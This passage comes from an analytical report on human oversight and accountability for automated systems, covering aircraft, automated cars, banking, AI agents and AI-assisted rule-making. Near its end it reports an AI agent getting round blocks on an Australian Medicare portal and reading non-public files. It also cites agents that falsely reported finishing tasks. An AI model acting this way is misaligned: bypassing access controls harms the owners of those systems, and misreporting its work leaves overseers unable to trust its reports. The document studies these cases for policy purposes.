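The Federal Aviation Administration was slow to act on the evidence against the assumption. After the first crash, it reminded pilots of the correct procedure and let the aircraft keep flying. The agency itself estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The second crash happened about three months later. Boeing has since changed the software. According to Crootof and colleagues, it also began to recommend simulator training after pilots used the wrong procedures in tests.

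Boeing had tested with pilots, so a law that merely required testing would not have prevented the crashes. The tests had to include everything else that would happen in the cockpit at the same time. A bank could make a similar mistake by testing its officer with one wrong score on a quiet morning, when in practice a faulty update would produce dozens of wrong scores and a queue of angry applicants. The crashes also weaken the case for leaving the subject to sector regulators, since few regulators know their industry better than aviation regulators do.

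### The ten seconds before a driver takes over

Rules for automated driving set the timing of the handover most precisely. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 kilometres per hour, and the 2023 text allows up to 130. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020).

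While such a system is on, it does all the driving, although the driver can take over at any time. If it cannot continue, it issues a "transition demand", which asks the driver to take control. The handover then follows these steps:

1. The system issues the demand as soon as it detects a failure or an unexpected event, such as missing lane markings. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop the car in time if the driver does nothing.
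2. It continues to drive, and switches off any film or game on the car's own screens.
3. Within four seconds, it makes the warning stronger.
4. If the driver still does not respond, it brings the car to a stop with the hazard lights on. It may not begin to do this until at least ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the hardest braking the system may aim for in this manoeuvre, it takes another 163 metres and nine seconds to stop. A car that held its speed until it began braking would therefore have to issue the demand at least 524 metres before a planned exit.

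The system must also check that the driver can take over. It issues a demand if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unfastens her belt. If it has detected fewer than two signs that she is available, such as blinking or moving her head, in the previous thirty seconds, it warns her. If she does not respond within fifteen seconds, it issues a demand. When she takes the wheel after a demand, the system must confirm that she is attentive, for instance by checking whether she is looking at the road.

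Someone can look at the road without understanding what is happening on it. A driver who has been watching a film may well have the loss of awareness that Endsley and Kiris studied. The regulation allows for this by requiring the car to stop if nobody responds, whereas Boeing's safety assessment depended on pilots responding correctly within about four seconds. But the regulation does not fully protect a driver who responds too soon, because she can take the wheel before she understands why she needs to.

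These rules do not apply to driver assistance systems, which help with steering and speed but need the driver to keep watching. UN Regulation No. 171, available on EUR-Lex, covers those systems and leaves responsibility with the driver. *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes the driver as ultimately responsible for assistance systems and the manufacturer as ultimately responsible for fully automated driving. A driver may therefore do equally little in two cars but have quite different responsibilities.

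### Who answers for the driving

UN Regulation No. 157 governs the car's design and leaves the driver's legal duties to national law. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out those duties for cars that the government authorises as self-driving. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately.

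Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test, and the rules must aim to ensure that the company is competent, reputable and financially sound. If the car needs a person who can take over, that person becomes the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself, and has immunity from offences arising from how the car drives.

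Suppose the loan officer goes home in such a car. Her position would depend on what happened and when:

| What happens | Is she immune? |
|---|---|
| The car speeds while driving itself | Yes |
| The car asks her to take over, and speeds before her time to respond runs out | Yes |
| She ignores the demand, her time runs out, and the car then speeds | Generally not |
| She ignores the demand, and the car stops dangerously because it fails to deal safely with her lack of response | Yes |
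| She takes over in time and at once hits a van that the car was already heading for | Yes, unless she drove less well than a careful and competent driver would |
| She is drunk | No, because the immunity does not cover the driver's condition |

The Act does not set the number of seconds she has to take control. The authorisation rules must be designed to give her enough time to prepare and take over, and to make sure that anyone who could legally sit in her seat, including disabled people, can perceive the demand. The car must drive safely while she prepares.

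In a December 2025 statement published by the UK Parliament, ministers described legal responsibilities as shifting to the company while the car drives itself. The company does not simply inherit her offences, though. If the car does something that would have been an offence by a human driver, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. It need not prove anything about anyone's state of mind. (Compensation is a separate matter. Under a 2018 law, the insurer generally pays an injured person first and may then claim the money from whoever was at fault.)

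This is a practical answer to Matthias's responsibility gap. The law names a responsible company before the car goes on the road, so the company cannot escape its duties by saying nobody could have predicted what the software did. It also provides the single responsible party that Crootof and colleagues found missing from the EU's draft AI Act.

The immunity has a practical weakness, because a driver who relies on it must prove that she was the user-in-charge and, normally, that her time to respond had not run out. Most of the evidence will be in the car's data. The UN regulation requires cars to record interactions between the system and the driver, but she can use the record only if she has access to it.

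### How much of the British law is in force

Most of this scheme does not yet apply. The updated text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* shows that neither the authorisation process nor the user-in-charge's immunity was in force on 11 June 2026. Two smaller changes in January extended the offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

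The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* lists ten draft principles, such as predicting hazards and behaving predictably. Consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026. In October the government still had to analyse the responses, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* by techUK, a technology trade association. It expected a consultation on the remaining rules around the turn of the year. In its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, the government aims to implement the Act in 2027, and the Department for Transport has said that this will be in the second half of the year, so nobody can say yet whether the immunity works in court.

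Marketing rules will arrive sooner. From 7 January 2027, companies may not call a vehicle "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has authorised the vehicle, and offenders face up to two years in prison, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that misleading names can lead drivers to think they don't need to watch the road. A similar rule for office software could reserve the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements that have passed a test, which would address the complaint about humanwashing.

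The transition demand would be harder to copy. The UN regulation requires a driving system to recognise every situation in which it must hand control back, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation. The bank's scoring system cannot flag parental leave for the loan officer, because nothing in the system registers that the leave matters. Lending also has no equivalent of stopping the car. The bank could hold a doubtful application until the officer had time for it, but an applicant who needed the money by Friday might lose the house she wanted to buy.

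### Three kinds of overseer

Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) that the law creates at least three different overseers: a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" and a "supply chain input". They have different relationships with the organisation that controls the automation, and different kinds of accountability. He therefore objects to treating human oversight as one thing, because a general theory would hide what each overseer is for.

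The bank could have all three:

| Legal form | Example at the bank | What a useful rule might secure |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision-maker | The officer who signs each decision | Enough time and information to decide differently, and reasons that she can give the applicant |
| System operator | An analyst who monitors the scoring software and can switch it off | Good alarms, practice with failures, and a plan for lending without the score |
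| Supply chain input | A contractor, paid per document, who corrects payslip data before the system scores it | A reasonable pace of work, and a contract that does not pass the blame down to her |

A general duty to let the overseer override the result would mean little for the contractor, who never sees a decision. Its effect would also differ between the officer, who can reverse a single refusal, and the analyst, who can stop all refusals.

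His distinction also limits what we can conclude from the industrial precedents. Pilots, train drivers, reactor operators and the user-in-charge of a car are all closest to system operators. The loan officer is, on paper, a final decision-maker. She needs to be able to defend a judgement about a person, not bring something under control in a few seconds, so design rules about colours and alarms would do little to help her.

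Goldenfein also sees oversight rules as management tools that organisations use to reconcile legal compliance with efficiency and to distribute liability. This would explain why a bank might keep an officer who catches few errors, since her signature may still help with both.

Some of his criticism goes too far. He says that work combining regulation with human factors engineering ignores context and treats all examples of oversight as effectively equivalent. This is unfair to Crootof and colleagues, who tell regulators to consider context. They point out that dignity is no reason to have a person decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile, but may be a good reason to keep a human judge in sentencing. He also says the evidence consistently shows that oversight does not improve performance, but staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that were wrong.

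The three forms can also be hard to tell apart. If the bank replaced the officer's signature with a veto, she would become more like a system operator while staying in the same job. If each form had its own law, the bank could choose whichever form carried the lightest duties. A general category would at least cover her before and after the change.

### One way of testing, with different rules

Supporters of a general approach can accept that the three overseers need different rules and still want a common method for testing them. The industrial regulators already use similar methods. A company says what the person has to do, writes down its assumptions about how people will perform, and tries out the equipment with people like those who will use it. After launch, it checks whether its assumptions were right. Some or all of these industries may not require every step in that form, but none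 of the steps depends on the equipment being a train or a reactor.

The bank could test each of its three overseers in this way. It could plant wrong scores in the officer's files, feed the analyst a simulated faulty update and time her response, and give the contractor some payslips with known mistakes. Each test would have a different pass mark and different legal consequences for failing.

A common way of describing systems would help too. An inspector could use the three types of set-up described by Chiodo and colleagues to compare a hospital with a bank. But these types are based on how much influence a person can have, not how well she uses it. Two loan officers who can both approve or refuse a loan would fall under the same type, even if one caught most of the wrong scores and the other caught none.

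A shared standard could require tests to include realistic failures, but someone who knows the setting would still have to design each test. Only people who understood aircraft would know that a failed sensor sets off several alerts at once, and even Boeing left those alerts out of its tests. Similarly, someone designing a test for lending would need to know that income falls during parental leave.

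The reply therefore supports only part of the case for a single domain. It justifies a common testing standard that different regulators could use, much as they already share statistical methods, but not a single pass mark or a single list of duties.

### What offices and homes lack

The industrial tests also depend on conditions that many uses of AI do not meet. Reactor operators and airline pilots hold licences and practise emergencies on simulators. A loan officer might get an afternoon's training, and someone who asks a chatbot about a pension usually gets none. That person also has no employer to reduce their workload or assign a second reviewer.

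Tasks in aviation and driving are also more stable. An aircraft maker cannot freely redesign a certified flight deck, and a lane keeping system may operate only on certain roads. By contrast, the bank's vendor can update the score at short notice. A general-purpose chatbot can draft a letter and then assess a job applicant, so nobody can list all its tasks in advance and test a representative user on each.

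Failures are also easier to recognise in the older industries. A crash is obvious, and investigators usually publish its causes, so regulators can base new tests on past accidents. A bank seldom learns which applicants it was wrong to refuse, so the errors it plants in its tests may not be the ones that occur in practice.

Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to. The FDA's approach works for devices that untrained patients use at home, because the company tests the design on people like them. Rules for automated cars likewise allow for an ordinary driver who does not respond. In both cases, the regulator makes the product safer for its users instead of expecting them to become experts. For consumer AI, the closest equivalent would be duties on the provider, such as a duty to prevent a chatbot from moving someone's pension until an adviser has checked the transfer.

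A bank could reduce its other problems at some cost. It could repeat its tests after each major update and refuse updates that arrived without notice. To find its hidden errors, it could lend small sums to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, after checking that they could afford the repayments. If those returning from parental leave repaid far more often than their scores predicted, the bank would have a real failure to plant in the officer's files. But it would lose money on some of the other loans, so few banks are likely to do this unless their regulator asks.

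## Whether AI agents leave a person to hold responsible

Even when she is rushed, the loan officer has one file, one score and one moment when she signs. Suppose the bank also buys AI agents that collect payslips, write to employers and update applicants' files. Each agent takes many small steps, few of which look like decisions about an applicant. A rule requiring a person to approve the output would first have to specify which of these steps counts as the output.

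### How many approvals one person would face

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles "dozens of items per hour", which means at least 24. If the loan officer supervised ten agents, each handling 24 items an hour, and had to approve every action, she would get 240 requests an hour, or 1,680 in a seven-hour day, and have 15 seconds for each. To give each request the seven minutes she now spends on a loan file, the bank would need 28 officers, and it would have little reason to use agents.

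The bank could ask her to approve only the actions that matter. If one in fifty did, she would get about 34 requests a day and have more than twelve minutes for each, which is better than her present job. But somebody would have to write a rule to select those actions, and she would never see a harmful action that the rule missed.

Some harms also become visible only across many actions. In the example by Baum and colleagues, the agent declines meetings for the research leader. Each refusal is reasonable because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision, since they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would have approved each refusal but objected to the pattern. The bank's agents might likewise ask for one more payslip whenever an applicant's income had changed. Each request would be reasonable,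 but parents returning from leave might wait weeks longer than other applicants.

### The Bank of England's doubts

In the spring of 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, defended the Bank's existing rules to Parliament. In June, she said in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum, that these rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Breeden, 2026). She thought that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic".

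In the speech, Breeden said that central banks must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are sufficient, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed". This goes further than her letter to Parliament, but it is more cautious than the Reuters report by Seers (2026), who took the speech as a signal that finance needs bespoke AI regulation.

Payments are an example of why she is worried. So far, agents have mostly recommended things to buy, and people have made the payments themselves. Companies are now working to automate payment too, so that someone could tell an agent to "book my holiday". Suppose it books a non-refundable hotel for the wrong month. The customer agreed to a holiday but never saw the booking, and the bank carried out a payment that looked authorised. The agent's maker may have had no dealings with the hotel. Breeden lists consent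 to multiple transactions and liability for mistaken ones among the biggest issues for regulators and industry. The Treasury intends to consult on how payment regulation should adapt.

In trading, AI agents at many firms could make a fall in prices worse by reacting in the same way to the same event, even if the supervisor at each firm sees only sensible trades. Breeden suggests exploring guardrails for the whole market, similar to the circuit breakers that halt trading. No individual firm could set these guardrails, so the authorities would have to answer for whether they were adequate.

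In January 2026, Singapore's government issued a voluntary framework for agentic AI that deals with approvals more directly. It asks organisations to restrict in advance what an agent can do, and to require a person's approval at significant points, such as before an action that is hard to reverse. The bank's agents could then collect payslips without approval but would need it to close an application. This makes the number of approvals manageable, but whoever chooses the significant points becomes as important as the person who gives the approvals.

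### Answering for limits set in advance

Baum and colleagues build their account around that earlier choice. They call it anticipatory oversight, and the person who exercises it is the "principal", for whom the agent acts. Before the agent starts, she writes down four things, which the bank's head of credit might fill in like this:

- **The agent's purposes.** It should complete applicants' files quickly and accurately.
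- **What it may and may not do.** It may write to an applicant and to the employer's payroll office, but to nobody else.
- **What it should take into account when the rules run out.** A drop in income may have an innocent explanation.
- **When it must stop and ask.** It refers the case to an officer if an applicant objects or two documents conflict.

The agent works within these limits. Afterwards the principal reads the record of what it did, looks for patterns she does not want, and revises the limits. If she found that parents returning from leave were waiting longer, she could have the agent ask about leave at the start. Officers would still step in when the agent asked for help, so the method reduces the number of approvals but does not eliminate them.

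When something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues hold the principal to "strict moral answerability", which means that she has to give an account of the harm even if she was not at fault. This applies whether or not she foresaw the particular action, because she gave up that kind of foresight when she delegated the work. She deserves blame only if she cannot justify what happened, excuse herself, or show that her role never required her to guard against that harm.

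The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to holding people answerable for harm they could not have foreseen. He holds that people are answerable only for conduct that reflects their judgement, and only if they had a chance, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener, who distinguishes the chance to prevent a particular harm from an earlier chance to guard against harms of that kind. The head of credit may have had no chance to stop a particular letter to the wrong employer, but her earlier chance to take precautions against such letters is enough to make her answerable.

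The outcome depends on what failed:

| What happened | Who answers | Whether they could have foreseen the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The limits were careless, or nobody read the records properly | The principal, who may also deserve blame | Usually, with reasonable care |
| The limits were reasonable and harm happened anyway | The principal, who owes an explanation | The type of harm, but perhaps not this instance |
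| The system could not follow reasonable limits | The provider | Often, if adequate tests would have revealed it |
| Several agents, or several principals' agents, caused it together | Baum and colleagues leave this open | Possibly nobody |

The principal and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, so neither can escape by pointing at the other.

This ensures that somebody must explain, but partly by asking for less than Matthias and Sparrow did. They wanted someone who could fairly be blamed or punished, whereas Baum and colleagues require only someone who owes an explanation. That may be enough when a loan is late. But an applicant who lost a house because of the delay would also want compensation, and Baum and colleagues do not say who should pay it.

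A second weakness is that the principal may not have chosen the limits freely. Baum and colleagues accept that employers and regulators shape the limits she can write. If the bank bought the agents first and then told the loan officer to draft their limits in an afternoon, she would be answerable for a system she could not refuse, making her a moral crumple zone at an earlier stage. A law based on this account should therefore place the duty on someone with the authority to reject the agents, and give that person time to read the records.

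The records can also be misleading. Baum and colleagues cite a study of working agents in which some reported finishing tasks they had not completed. They conclude that current systems do not seem to meet their conditions, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents until the systems do. This conclusion makes their proposal much stricter than it first appears. A company that documented limits for its agents but ignored the conclusion would have little control over them.

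### When AI helps to set the limits

A principal with thousands of agents might want an AI system to propose the limits as well. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, considers delegation of this kind, mainly by AI companies and governments. He looks to American administrative law for guidance. Congress delegates work to agencies that know more than it does and may drift from the purpose it gave them, and courts that know less than the agencies have to review what they do. His proposals follow from the ways in which the law copes with this:

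- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of great importance. People should likewise give an AI system a specific task, and might keep some subjects, such as military uses of autonomous AI, under close human direction.
- Courts check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, even where they cannot judge whether it chose correctly. An AI system should also have to give reasons and follow a set procedure.
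- Agencies publish proposed rules and respond to comments. An AI system that helps to make rules should have to take account of what the public says.

One of Caputo's examples is a threshold that determines when a company must run a full safety evaluation of its AI. An AI system could do the research and propose the threshold, but Caputo says the decision to accept it "might still need to rest with an accountable human". That person would answer for the result, but could foresee only the harm that the reasons and evidence revealed. If a flaw in the AI system's analysis made the threshold too high, the person might have followed every step of the procedure and still had no way of knowing.

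Procedure works for agencies partly because people can be held responsible for what an agency does. A court can strike down an agency's rule, a committee can question the agency's head, and a president can usually dismiss that person. None of these pressures works on an AI system, so the human who accepts its proposal has to face them all. In reply to a related worry, Caputo says that researchers may eventually understand why an AI system made a choice better than courts understand officials. If so, the system's stated reasons would be worth more than an agency's. Until then, an AI system could satisfy a duty to give reasons by offering plausible reasons that played no part in its choice.

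Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and he does not work out who would be liable. His test is most useful for deciding what to delegate. The bank could let an AI system propose how many files to audit each week, because the head of credit could check the result against the errors the audits found. She would have more trouble defending a proposal from the system to stop auditing altogether, whatever reasons came with it.

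### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. One company built the agent, set its task and ran it, so the case doesn't raise the hard questions about several companies' agents acting together.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The portal, meant to give researchers aggregated figures, blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent got round the blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government tabled in November, adds that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a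 small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and ministers described the effect as minor.

So OpenAI authorised the research and chose the conditions in which the agent worked. Nobody in Australia had authorised access to the non-public files. The dates, in Australian time, show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
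| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform the national cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
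| 17 September | The agency briefs advisers to the minister for government services |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

The notice reached Australia 83 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, and that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The company's security team had known about the breach for weeks by the time of that meeting.

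The government's handling of the incident also delayed an answer to the public. Services Australia rated it as low impact, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. An agency can have good reasons to keep quiet while it repairs a website, but this one should have been demanding an explanation, and it also had to account for an awkward failure of its own.

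### Who answered, and for what

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered for the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called OpenAI's response "not good enough" and said the company should have told those affected much sooner, but had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

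This was most of what Bovens means by accountability, but it lacked a consequence. OpenAI has apologised to Australians but, according to HeadTopics, is not expected to face any penalty. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

OpenAI probably did not foresee that this agent would enter this portal. But it could have foreseen that an agent searching the internet would meet websites that refused its requests, especially an agent without the usual safeguards, and it could have set a limit for that situation. If it set no limit, it took too little care beforehand. If it set one and the agent ignored it, the fault lay in a system OpenAI had built. The company would be answerable in either case on Baum and colleagues' account, as both principal and provider.

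But their account does not fully cover the case, because it deals with principals who are people and leaves institutions for later work. Somebody at OpenAI decided to run an agent without the usual safeguards, and somebody else may have typed the question about medical spending. The second person would be easier to find, but it would be wrong to blame them. British banks avoid having to search for the responsible person by naming a manager in advance. Similarly, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* now advises organisations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for risks from their own use of AI.

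Even a named executive would need help to learn what the agents had done. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If a person spent one minute on each run, a single billion would take about 10,800 years of seven-hour working days. OpenAI has said that its AI models are helping with the review, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. The people who answer for its agents therefore already rely partly on other AI systems to learn what those agents did, so Caputo's question about delegation applies to inspecting records as well as writing rules.

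### What Australia has done since

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident, though the government did not publish the review's findings. The government plans an AI safety regulator that can evaluate models and impose significant penalties, and intends to introduce legislation in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese also said that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The recommendation on reporting asks the government only to "consider" making it mandatory within a time limit, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a small blog that tracks such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that companies currently decide for themselves whether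 to tell anyone, and both said that they would welcome a duty to report.

OpenAI says that it learned of the breach only in August. If a reporting deadline had run from then, even immediate notice would have shortened the 83-day delay by only 29 to 40 days. The rest of the time passed because nobody had looked at what the agent did. Such a deadline also favours companies that monitor little, the problem that Reed and colleagues saw in finance. Australia plans some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly, but the law would also have to require companies to inspect their agents' records.

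The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Home affairs minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors would not need to find an employee who foresaw the harm. If the offence included a defence for companies that had taken proper precautions, a court would look at the limits a company had set, how it had tested them and how often it had read the records. Without that defence, even a careful company could be convicted over an agent's unforeseeable act, which would go further than the duty to explain that Baum and colleagues defend.
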